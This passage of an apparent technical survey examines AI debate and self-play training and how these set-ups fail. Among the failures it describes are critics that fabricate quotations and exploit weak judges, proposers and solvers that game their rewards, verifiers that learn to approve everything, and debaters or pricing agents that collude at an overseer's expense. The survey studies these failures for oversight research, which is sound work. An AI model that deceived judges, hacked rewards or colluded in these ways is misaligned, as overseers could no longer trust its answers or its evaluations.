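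When the solver couldn't rebut, the critic relied mainly on bluffing. It fabricated quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and wrote in capitals. When the solver could rebut, it replied in bold type and accused the critic in turn, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. A rebuttal makes a false accusation riskier for the critic because the solver can point to what it actually wrote. Allowing one seems to have helped, even though neither player argued the way the researchers hoped.

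### Better answers from a compromised judge

A concurrent study, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, used a similar game with Qwen3-30B-A3B as both players and, in its main runs, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge, which rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer version of the game, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

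Accuracy can rise while the judge fails, as in the second row of the table, because right answers still win more often than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the starting point. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which came from an easier dataset, and judge most solutions correctly, while the Gemini solver and critic both still had much to learn. They think the other team limited Qwen's private reasoning to 768 tokens because it already did so well. Some of the Qwen solver's improvement may therefore have come from using abilities it already had within a tighter limit, which would require less from the reward than learning new mathematics.

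The rules also differed. In the concurrent study, the critic always had the last word and could write messages several times longer than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues' early runs suggest that length alone can give the critic control of the game. The concurrent study also used a single random seed per run, so its results show that this kind of exploitation can happen, but not how much accuracy debate adds.

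The two sets of results also leave open whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues concluded from their preliminary runs that it does. But they cite another study that imitated training by selecting the best of many sampled responses. In that study, optimising the critic as well as the solver added little.

### Is competitive debate just cheap talk?

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that the problem is competition itself. They analyse debates in which two models defend opposite answers, and conclude that the game reduces to cheap talk. In their main result, the judge first chooses a rule for turning the debate into a verdict, and the debaters then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the judge. As a result, the judge errs exactly as often as it would without a debate.

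The proof has two steps. First, the judge can always ignore the debate, so it need not do worse than it would without one. Second, the debaters have a babbling equilibrium whatever rule the judge chooses, so the judge can't do better.

The second step assumes that the same messages are available and affect the judge in the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. This assumption fails when evidence can be checked. Suppose half of all solutions contain an error, and the judge rejects a solution only if the critic points to a line that the judge can confirm is wrong. The critic can win only by finding such a line, which correct solutions don't have. If the critic finds 80% of the real errors, the judge is right 90% of the time, compared with 50% without the debate. Babbling is no longer a best reply to this rule. Since the judge chooses first, one such rule is enough to refute the result.

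Imperfect checking lies between these cases. If the judge also wrongly confirms an error in 30% of correct solutions, its accuracy falls to 75%. If false accusations succeed as often as true ones, the critic's message is cheap talk again, and judge hacking moves a debate toward that point.

When messages are cheap talk and both debaters know the answer, competitive debate has no informative equilibrium, which is worse than Chen and colleagues claim. The truth changes neither what the debaters can say nor how the judge reacts, so they face the same zero-sum contest whether the answer is right or wrong. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum contest has the same value, so the judge must accept right and wrong answers at the same rate in all of them. Chen and colleagues reconcile their result with earlier successes of competitive debate by supposing that those debaters reached an informative equilibrium.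 Since none exists in this game, the successes must have come from evidence or from debaters who weren't playing optimally.

Chen and colleagues instead propose collaborative debate, in which each debater's payoff is the information its messages carry about the right answer. They prove that this does at least as well as competitive debate. The comparison favors collaboration, because they score competitive debate at its worst equilibrium and collaborative debate at its best. An overseer would also need to know the right answers to give that reward. In their experiments, they only prompted the models to collaborate.

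Those experiments asked pairs of models whether a response by GPT-4 contained an error. The score was F2, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged responses that really have an error) and recall $R$ (the share of faulty responses that get flagged):

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, competitive debate averaged 24.9, compared with 82.1 for collaborative debate, because the judge let most of the errors through. On other pairs, part of the gap arose because the collaborative version skipped the debate whenever the two models already agreed. Giving the competitive version the same rule narrowed the gap but did not close it.

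F2 is a poor measure of whether the judge learned anything. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a checker that flagged every response would score about 89. Collaborative debate averaged between 79 and 86, depending on the pair of models. The results show that competitive prompts made these judges too lenient, but they don't show that collaboration gave an overseer much information.

The debaters could quote the task's requirements as evidence, and a program marked whether each quotation was exact. Removing this check from collaborative debate lowered the average score only from 86.20 to 86.15. An exact quotation shows that a requirement exists, but not that the response violates it, so a misleading argument can pass the check.

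### What consensus throws away

Chen and colleagues also analyse debates in which the models try to agree. They model agreement as a filter that removes the points in dispute, and prove that an ideal judge does at least as well with the full transcript as with the filtered one. Extra information can't mislead an ideal judge, but a real judge might do better without some of it.

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions separately, then see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. In 6,925 discussions, a correct majority became a wrong one 253 times. Keeping the initial majority every time would have prevented 251 of these losses but also 804 corrections. Discussion therefore raised accuracy by about eight percentage points.

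So discussion does lose some useful disagreement, but in this test it corrected more errors than it introduced. The results varied widely between models. The DeepSeek model never lost a correct majority, while one Qwen model lost almost half of its correct majorities. The test compares discussion with no discussion, so it doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem, which compares agreement with the full transcript.

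### Learning from verdicts alone

All this theory assumes the debaters know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* drops that assumption. For each question, the solver and critic see one verdict and never the true answer, and they have to learn the judge's rule as they go. The paper counts how many wrong answers the solver gives while learning.

The paper first shows that a critic needs the right objective. A solver with a correct answer and an irrefutable argument beats every critic, so in the worst case all critics lose every round. A critic that only minimises its worst-case losses therefore has no reason to prefer one strategy to another. Such a critic may give replies that let a wrong answer stand, and in one example the solver then errs on at least a quarter of all questions on average. The paper proposes counting only the rounds the critic could have won.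 The solver's wrong answers can then never outnumber the two players' avoidable losses.

A second example seems to favor cooperation more strongly, but the result depends on a weak definition of optimal play. Competing debaters can be wrong on half of all questions even with the better target, while cooperating ones are wrong at most once. On the harder of the example's two kinds of question, the right answer is always 0, but a hostile critic can defeat it half the time unless the solver guesses a hidden argument. The easier kind is a single question whose answer the judge reveals after one attempt. Because the solver can't avoid losing half the time on the hard kind, it still counts as optimal in the worst case if it keeps guessing at random on the easy question. A competing solver that remembered the judge's verdict would also make at most one mistake.

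The results on unreliable judges are more worrying, and they apply even to debaters who cooperate. Suppose the best learner would make $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, and the real judge gives at most $k$ wrong verdicts. For some tasks, every learner then makes on the order of $k\times d$ mistakes. If $d$ is 20 and the judge is wrong on 100 of 10,000 questions, the learner makes about 2,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. A learner that saw labels, 100 of them wrong, would make something like 165 mistakes on a comparable task.

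These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts occur where they do the most damage. Kenton and colleagues' solver improved even though its judge made many mistakes. But a critic that searches for the judge's weak points makes errors less random, so the worst case is more relevant to debate than to ordinary noisy data.

### Judges who check and judges who take the critic's word

The difference between evidence and cheap talk also appears in judges' behaviour. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), tested untrained critics on programming and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and didn't help the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge treated the critique as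 a claim to verify instead of merely summarising it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about little-known technologies in three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one claim and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range expected by chance.

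The human result is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. The debate corrected more mistaken beliefs than it created, but people guessing at random would fairly often get 53 right, so the answers after the debate may not have been much more accurate than guesses.

AI judges started with much more knowledge, and the results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. After the debate, its verdicts were no better than guessing, so an overseer would have learned more by asking it without a debate.

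Using several judges helped in some arrangements. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Requiring a consensus lowered the accuracy of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which most judges had been given the correct background belief, where accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels, with seven judges drawn from five models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. A critic's trick should work less often on a varied panel because different models are less likely to share a weakness.

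Carro and colleagues didn't test that directly, because their debaters only followed prompts and never trained against a judge. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned what swayed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by arguing before it throughout training. A critic with that much practice against people might exploit them just as easily. A word limit that balances the game for one judge may also be too high for another.

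## Self-play on tasks the model sets itself

In self-play on generated tasks, the model writes the questions as well as answering them, whereas a debate starts from a question someone else chose. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version in which one model plays both proposer and solver, given only a prompt that names a topic. The proposer writes a problem and the solver answers it several times. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer earns 0 if the answers are all the same, which suggests the problem is too easy, or all different, which suggests it is too hard. Otherwise it earns 1.

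With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79.1% to 94.8%, and on linear equations from 44.0% to 60.0%. A comparison run that rewarded only the format of the answers reached 82.6% and 55.3%. The model seems to have become better at multiplication, while most of its improvement in algebra may have come from better formatting.

For programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction its program passes. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if the program passes some but not all of the tests. The proposer can exploit this rule by writing an easy problem with one wrong test. A correct program then passes four of the five tests, and the proposer gets its full reward for a problem that teaches the solver nothing.

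### Tasks too easy or too complicated to teach anything

Like an attacker trained with GRPO, the solver learns nothing from a task if its attempts all succeed or all fail. If attempts succeed with probability $s$, the variance of their rewards is $s(1-s)$, which is highest when $s$ is ½. A common reward for the proposer, given in *CompassPlay* (2026), is $1-s$ for tasks on which some attempts succeed and some fail, and 0 for all other tasks.

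This reward discourages easy tasks, but a proposer can run out of hard ones. Once the solver has mastered everything the proposer is likely to write, every task it writes earns 0 and neither role can learn more. A harder task would earn more, so this is a failure of exploration and not an equilibrium, as with attackers that never try an attack.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 maths problems written in Lean, a language whose compiler checks proofs. For each problem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a related but simpler one, and the solver attempted both. When the team froze the proposer, the supply of new problems worth training on shrank as the solver improved.

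*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, an overview by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), reports that trained proposers can also drift towards tasks the model has already mastered. In one of its examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 on maths benchmarks over three rounds, and further rounds added little or made it worse. That method trained the model on its own labels, so errors in the labels may explain the plateau just as well as easy tasks do.

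When Bailey and colleagues trained the proposer on the solver's success rate alone, its problems became needlessly complicated. After about 4 million generations, it began writing theorems whose conclusions joined many statements with "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

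To see why this can earn more reward, suppose a conclusion joins five statements with "or", the solver can prove only one of them, and it picks one at random. Each attempt then succeeds 20% of the time. Over eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.63 on average, counting its reward as 0 when all eight fail. A useful problem that the solver proves half the time earns only 0.50. The fault is in the reward, which measures difficulty rather than usefulness. Lean still checks every proof, so the overseer isn't misled about which answers are right, but the training is wasted.

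The remedy was a third role, the Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new problem for how closely it relates to its unsolved target and how simply and naturally it is stated. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. With the Guide, the problems kept roughly the same form as the originals throughout training.

The effect on results was smaller. From fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues predicted that self-play would level off at 67.1% of problems solved with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That 1.6-point gap is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which they treat differences with caution, although the version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training. When they removed both the Guide and the link to unsolved problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. Most of the benefit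 therefore seems to come from tying each new problem to an unsolved one.

The researchers also did part of the Guide's work themselves. During a long trial run, they looked for flaws in the generated problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. A proposer might still find flaws the researchers missed. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because what makes a problem useful changes as the solver improves.

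Another approach is to reward the proposer for questions of medium difficulty. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on questions about long documents, and gives the proposer a reward of 1 when half of the attempts succeed and about 0.08 when one in eight does. The $1-s$ reward would give that harder question 0.875. The medium target worked best in *SPELL*'s tests, but Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* that a similar target lowered accuracy by 2%.

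Chae and colleagues used Absolute Zero, a self-play system in which a Python interpreter supplies the right answers. In SPELL, the proposer writes the reference answers, and some are wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a wrong reference usually pushes the success rate close to 0 or 1, where SPELL's reward is low. Absolute Zero needs less protection from wrong references, which may explain the different results.

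### When the solver becomes too predictable

Training also tends to reduce a model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Attackers that repeat one tactic are an example, but in self-play one player's loss of variety also harms the other player. If a solver gives its most common answer to a task 99% of the time, eight attempts will all match about 92% of the time, and the proposer gets no reward when they do.

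When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method similar to GRPO, the solver's entropy collapsed, its success rates bunched at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. Self-play then gave the same projected solve rate as CISPO without a proposer. The problem disappeared when they trained the solver only on successful proofs of problems it solved no more than half the time.

Chae and colleagues found that entropy also fell in Absolute Zero, though more slowly when the proposer was frozen. Freezing the proposer preserves some variety, but in Bailey and colleagues' system it also left the solver short of new tasks. The trained models beat the originals when each had only a few attempts at a problem, while the originals seemed slightly better with many attempts, though the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play may thus have led the models to give good answers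 more often without adding many new ones.

### Why rewarding agreement can lock in wrong answers

Many questions have no compiler or interpreter to check the answers, so developers reward agreement instead. Suppose the solver gives answer $k$ to a question with probability $p_k$, and each answer earns the share of a large group that matches it. Answer $k$ then earns $p_k$, and the average reward is

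$$\sum_k p_k^2.$$

This formula doesn't depend on the correct answer, so the reward reaches its maximum of 1 if the solver always gives the same answer, right or wrong.

Training strengthens answers that earn more than average. With only two possible answers, and $p$ as the probability of the right one, a simple model of this process is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

If $p$ starts above ½ it rises to 1, and if it starts below ½ it falls to 0. *Co-RL* (2026) proves the same pattern for majority-vote rewards, with an unstable equilibrium at exactly ½. A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that on questions with more than two possible answers, the model converges on the answer it already favours.

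Training on agreement can look like learning. Suppose the solver has a 60% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of another 40, for an average accuracy of 52%. Training on agreement makes it always right on the first group and always wrong on the second, so accuracy rises to 60%. But the overseer could have reached 60% without training, by taking a majority vote over many of the original model's answers to each question.

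Accuracy can also fall much further. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes majority-vote training that improves a model at first and then collapses. One reason is that the same model answers every question, so it can converge on one answer for all of them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on science questions began giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. In two published examples, its reasoning reached the right answers, 68.4 grams of sucrose and a formula for a wheel's top speed, before it answered 0. It earned the full reward because every sample agreed.

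Rewards for confidence or low entropy have the same weakness, because they all reinforce what the model already prefers, as *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) points out. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead requires answers to a question to agree with answers to a reworded version of it. With this requirement, the accuracy of the majority answer stayed stable on a set of maths problems, while it dropped sharply under plain majority voting. The requirement makes collapse harder to reach, but collapse is still an equilibrium, since a model that always answers 0 also gives matching answers to both versions.

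### Peer prediction and what it assumes

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to pay people for honest product reviews. In an example from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), half of all products are good. Customers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A customer who dislikes a product still expects the next customer to like it with probability 54%. If the site pays her for matching the next review, she can expect to earn more by saying she liked it.

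Peer prediction, the proposed remedy, uses one customer's review to predict the next customer's. A "like" implies a 71% chance that the next customer will like the product, and a "dislike" implies 54%. The first customer then earns the logarithm of the probability this prediction gave to the next customer's actual review. If the next customer is honest, a first customer who disliked the product earns −0.69 on average by saying so and −0.75 by falsely reporting a "like", so honesty is an equilibrium.

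Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium, though. If everyone always reports a "like", each person scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, and switching to a "dislike" would lower that person's score to −0.62. Honest reporting scores −0.63 on average, so people score higher in the uninformative equilibrium.

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a way to remove this advantage. Suppose two reporters answer yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Each reporter is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they always say yes, they agree 100% of the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the agreement expected by chance, which they estimate by comparing the two reporters' answers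 to different questions.

| What both reporters do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across unrelated questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they believe | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Say yes to the longer half of the items, whatever the truth | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Honesty now scores higher than always saying yes, but only as high as systematic lying. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each question has a nonzero chance of reaching a trusted reporter who answers truthfully and is right more than half the time.

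The last row breaks an assumption of their model, which is that people who make no effort guess at random and so agree only by chance. Copies of a language model are similar enough to share a habit, such as approving long solutions, without deliberately coordinating. The subtraction removes the reward for a constant answer, but not the reward for a shared response to some irrelevant feature of the question.

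The repair also works only if there are many similar questions and reporters are right at least half the time. The reward for honesty shrinks when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of the answers are yes, the reward falls from 0.18 to about 0.03.

When two people report separately and are rewarded just for agreeing, honesty is still an equilibrium, because a person who believes the answer is yes expects the other to agree 68% of the time. Always saying yes is also an equilibrium, but a bad one that they might avoid. When one model produces both reports with the same weights, training changes them together and can move straight to whatever earns the most reward, so plain agreement is a bad reward to train on.

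*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. An answer earns reward for how much it improves another model's prediction of a third model's answer:

$$\log \Pr(\text{other answer}\mid\text{this answer})-\log \Pr(\text{other answer}).$$

If every model always answers 0, the second term is already at its maximum, and the reward is zero. But if two models share a misconception about a question, one model's wrong answer helps predict the other's just as a right answer would.

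### Filtering the tasks

Developers can also control which tasks enter training. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that acted as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote short Python programs, and the solver had to predict their output. A filter ran each program twice and rejected it if it failed or gave different outputs.

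The solver earned reward either for giving the true output (a grounded reward) or for agreeing with its other answers. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the tests on a twin task in a small artificial language, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the twin task.

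| Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

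On Python, the filter mattered far more than the reward. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, side effects or the display of decimals. A solver rewarded for matching the true output can't learn much from such programs, because that output is partly an accident of one run. If the reward had only been uninformative, accuracy should have stayed near 0.14, so training on these programs probably also damaged abilities the model already had.

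Rewarding agreement made the problem worse, because a solver can agree with itself even when a program has no definite output. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy was close to 1, the maximum. A better reward on ordinary tasks would not have helped, because the solver could earn the full reward most easily on the ambiguous ones.

The twin language can't produce ambiguous outputs, so solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting accuracy there even without the filter. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, which suggests that ambiguous outputs are not the only cause of that failure. The twin test used 150 problems per run, too few to conclude much from the difference between 0.58 and 0.60, but enough to clearly show the fall to 0.18.

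Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter was enough for stability under every reward they tested. This probably doesn't hold in general. Majority-vote training collapsed on the science questions, where the model learned to answer 0, even though those questions came from an existing dataset and not from a proposer. A filter can ensure that a right answer exists, but an agreement reward works only if the model also favours that answer. Pu and colleagues' filter also relied on running the programs, so the successful runs still used an outside check.

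Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster on Python when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues attribute this to such a proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, which make it easy for the solver's answers to converge.

The payoffs suggest another possible reason. This proposer gets the most reward when the solver is wrong about the true output, so it is pushed towards questions on which the solver's most common answer is wrong. An agreement reward does the most harm on those questions. A proposer that relies on its own claims finds them less reliably. Whatever the reason, the effect is on speed, since both runs ended near zero. On the twin task, the run with the truthful proposer finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

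**Leaks in the filter.** Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected programs through, scoring the solver by agreement and the proposer by its own claims. With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but collapsed to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several coding tests hid this collapse because it stayed at or above its starting level until the leak reached 70%.

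The training gap gives the earliest warning, but calculating it requires true answers, which developers who rely on agreement usually lack. The thresholds are also approximate. In a run that used a strict filter for 150 steps before a 5% leak was introduced, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. The same leak had done almost no harm when it was present from the start.

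A strict filter can also leave the solver with too few new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the older tasks. Loosening the filter did not help. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to a lack of tasks at the right difficulty, and suggest adding some from outside.

The proposer's reward can discourage bad tasks, though a filter also keeps the solver from training on those that still appear. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), conventional optimisation software solves each proposed problem. The proposer earns 0 for an invalid problem, and only a limited reward for a valid one if the proposer's own code gets a different result.

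### When the model also marks the answers

Exact checks work poorly for questions about documents, because a right answer can take many forms. SPELL therefore adds a verifier, which decides whether the solver's answer means the same as the proposer's reference answer. One model acts as proposer, solver and verifier, and in early experiments it learned a way to avoid useful work in each role.

| Role | What went wrong | Repair |
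|---|---|---|
| Proposer | It kept asking similar, trivial questions about the same document | Show it recent solved questions and new documents, and ask for something harder |
| Solver | It earned reward for fragments of the reference answer, so it wrote phrases such as "The answer is" | Require the whole reference answer |
| Verifier | It learned from its own majority verdict and came to mark every answer correct | Compare its verdicts with a text-matching rule on questions where the rule works |

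The verifier's failure is the same "always yes" outcome. Each vote is rewarded for matching the majority of the verifier's own votes, so every vote is rewarded if the verifier approves everything. The text-matching rule breaks this pattern because it doesn't use the verifier's votes. However, it relies on the proposer's reference answer, so it can't detect when that answer is wrong.

The repaired reward rule for the solver is too lenient. It rewards any response that contains the reference answer, so a solver could list several candidates and earn full reward if one of them matches.

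Despite these weaknesses, the finished system raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.2 to 47.2 on benchmarks with independent answers. Yang and colleagues then removed the repairs one at a time. The score fell by 2.9 points without the memory of earlier questions and by 1.5 points without the check on the verifier. Freezing the verifier lowered the score by only 0.4 points. For a model that can already compare two answers well, leaving the verifier untrained may be the simplest way to stop it from learning to approve everything.

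## Collusion between players and misuse of what nobody checks

Players collude when they jointly stick to strategies that benefit them more than the intended play would, at the overseer's expense. They have to stick to these strategies because one of them could usually gain briefly by deviating. In debate, a critic colludes if it stays silent about a flaw it knows of in the solver's answer in exchange for the same treatment later.

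A critic may fail to report a flaw because it is colluding or because it can't see the flaw, and the transcript looks the same in both cases. Two models that learned from similar data may miss the same flaw. Raising the reward for exposing flaws can help to tell collusion from a shared blind spot, because it gives a colluding critic a reason to report the flaw but doesn't help a critic that can't see it.

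### Why opposed rewards leave nothing to share

In a one-round zero-sum game, the players cannot both gain by colluding. Let $v$ be the most that the first player can guarantee itself on average, whatever the other does. The second player can then guarantee itself $-v$. Any agreement gives the first player some $w$ and the second $-w$. If $w$ is below $v$, the first player does better alone, and if $w$ is above $v$, the second does. Both would therefore accept an agreement only if $w = v$, which gives each player what it could already guarantee itself.

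That still allows ties. Two evenly matched debaters each win half their debates, whether they both argue carefully or both argue carelessly. Careless debate is unstable only because either debater could win more often by arguing carefully.

The argument assumes that the players' rewards are opposed, that later rounds don't affect how either player plays, and that training optimizes each player only for its own reward. The first assumption rarely holds exactly, because a KL penalty lowers each player's reward without raising the other's. Suppose a win is worth 1, a careful argument incurs a penalty of 0.1, and a careful debater beats a careless one 90% of the time. Each cell gives the first debater's average payoff, then the second's.

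| First debater | Second is careful | Second is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| Careless | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both debaters would prefer 0.5 each to 0.4 each. But in a single round, each does better by arguing carefully, whatever the other does, so both argue carefully. This is a prisoner's dilemma whose outcome benefits the overseer.

### How patience brings collusion back

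Now let the debaters meet again and again, and let each value a payoff in the next round at $\delta$ times the same payoff now. They could both argue carelessly until one of them breaks the pact, and carefully ever after. Breaking it gains 0.3 at once and loses 0.1 in every later round, so the pact holds if

$$\frac{0.1\,\delta}{1-\delta}\ge 0.3,\quad\text{or}\quad \delta\ge 0.75.$$

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) gives the same condition in general form, that the losses from punishment must outweigh the gains from deviating. With a penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.1, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.975, so only very patient players would collude in a nearly zero-sum game. The pact also needs an open-ended future. If both debaters know which round is the last, they will argue carefully in it whatever happened before, so neither can be punished for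 arguing carefully in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

Without the penalty, the two payoffs add up to 1 in every round, and no amount of patience can sustain the pact. A debater who breaks it gains 0.4 and loses nothing from the punishment, because each debater gets 0.5 either way. The same holds for any zero-sum game. Each player can guarantee its usual value in all later rounds, so it loses nothing by playing its best reply now. Every round of an equilibrium must therefore be an equilibrium of the one-round game. Repetition adds no new bad outcomes, but it keeps any that the single round already allowed.

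The third assumption is doubtful when one model plays both sides. Beth Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate would probably use two copies of the same model, and Kenton and colleagues trained one model in both roles. If training credited each role with the players' combined reward, each would receive 1.0 when both were careless and 0.8 when both were careful, so carelessness would require no patience. A debater that expects its copy to make the same choice would also choose carelessness, because its own reward would be 0.5 rather than 0.4.

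Without the penalty, both of that debater's options would be worth 0.5, so any aim that the two copies share outside the game, such as getting the judge to trust them, could determine its choice. Opposed training rewards do not ensure that the models have opposed goals.

### Whether training for immediate reward is enough

Developers can try to secure the second assumption through myopic training, which trains each player only on its immediate reward. In a forum exchange about debate, one participant raised the standard objection that non-zero-sum scoring may give debaters an incentive to collude. The second participant replied that this worry treats the training process too much like a person. If training is myopic and every incentive in a prisoner's dilemma favors defection, they argued, the trained players will defect. They granted that some training methods don't work this way and that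 developers would have to avoid them. A model might also develop its own goals and collude to reach them, which would require other safeguards.

Most of the measured evidence comes from pricing algorithms. In these simulations, two sellers repeatedly set prices, and both would earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive one. Many of the simulations use Q-learning, in which an algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, varied the sellers' patience $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.95 and obtained outcomes ranging from competitive to collusive.

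A theorem in Nisan and Zerah's *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) supports the forum reply. It covers learners that almost never choose an action that has nearly always done worse than some alternative. Two such sellers end up within two steps of the competitive price on the grid of allowed prices. The theorem doesn't cover Q-learners, because they count future payoffs and so can learn that a price cut today leads to a price war tomorrow. A weaker condition, doing as well on average as the best fixed price, isn't enough, since Nisan and Zerah construct learners that meet it and still reach arbitrarily high prices.

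But ignoring the future doesn't always prevent collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study myopic learners in a prisoner's dilemma that update their estimate of an action only when they take it:

1. While both cooperate, each learns that cooperation pays well. Occasional experiments also show that defecting pays even better.
2. One switches to defection and the other soon follows, so the estimated value of defecting falls.
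3. Neither has cooperated much in the meantime, so their estimates of cooperation are still high. Both go back to it, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle depends on stale estimates, not threats, and it disappears if the learners update every action at the same speed. Myopic training is therefore a safeguard only if the learner also compares its actions accurately.

In a randomised test of a related idea, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026, *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*) found that sellers that always met the same partner earned more than sellers whose partners changed. The difference was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Prices rose just as much when the sellers couldn't see each other's prices and so couldn't punish each other. An auditor who looked only for threats would have missed the effect.

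In that experiment, a Q-learning table set the prices, and the language model attached to it had almost no influence. When Arslan and colleagues trained the language model alone by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, it never reached a collusive outcome. This is mildly reassuring for alignment schemes, but the model had only half a billion parameters and a short training run. Larger Qwen models, which the researchers prompted but did not train, charged more with a permanent partner when the prompt left out the rival's price, but two other model families did not. A model may therefore tend to cooperate in a game even if training in that game would not have produced the tendency.

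The learning rule can also push players toward collusion. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse players that are more likely to try something new when they earn less, so outcomes that leave one player badly off don't last. In their analysis, firms always end up colluding if they are patient enough, remember enough and can observe each other well enough. According to *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), a Q-learner playing against itself can learn to cooperate if it remembers the previous round, but learners without memory have no stable, fully cooperative outcome.

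The players in all these games can gain together, so their interests are only partly opposed. The results therefore don't show that a zero-sum debate would go the same way.

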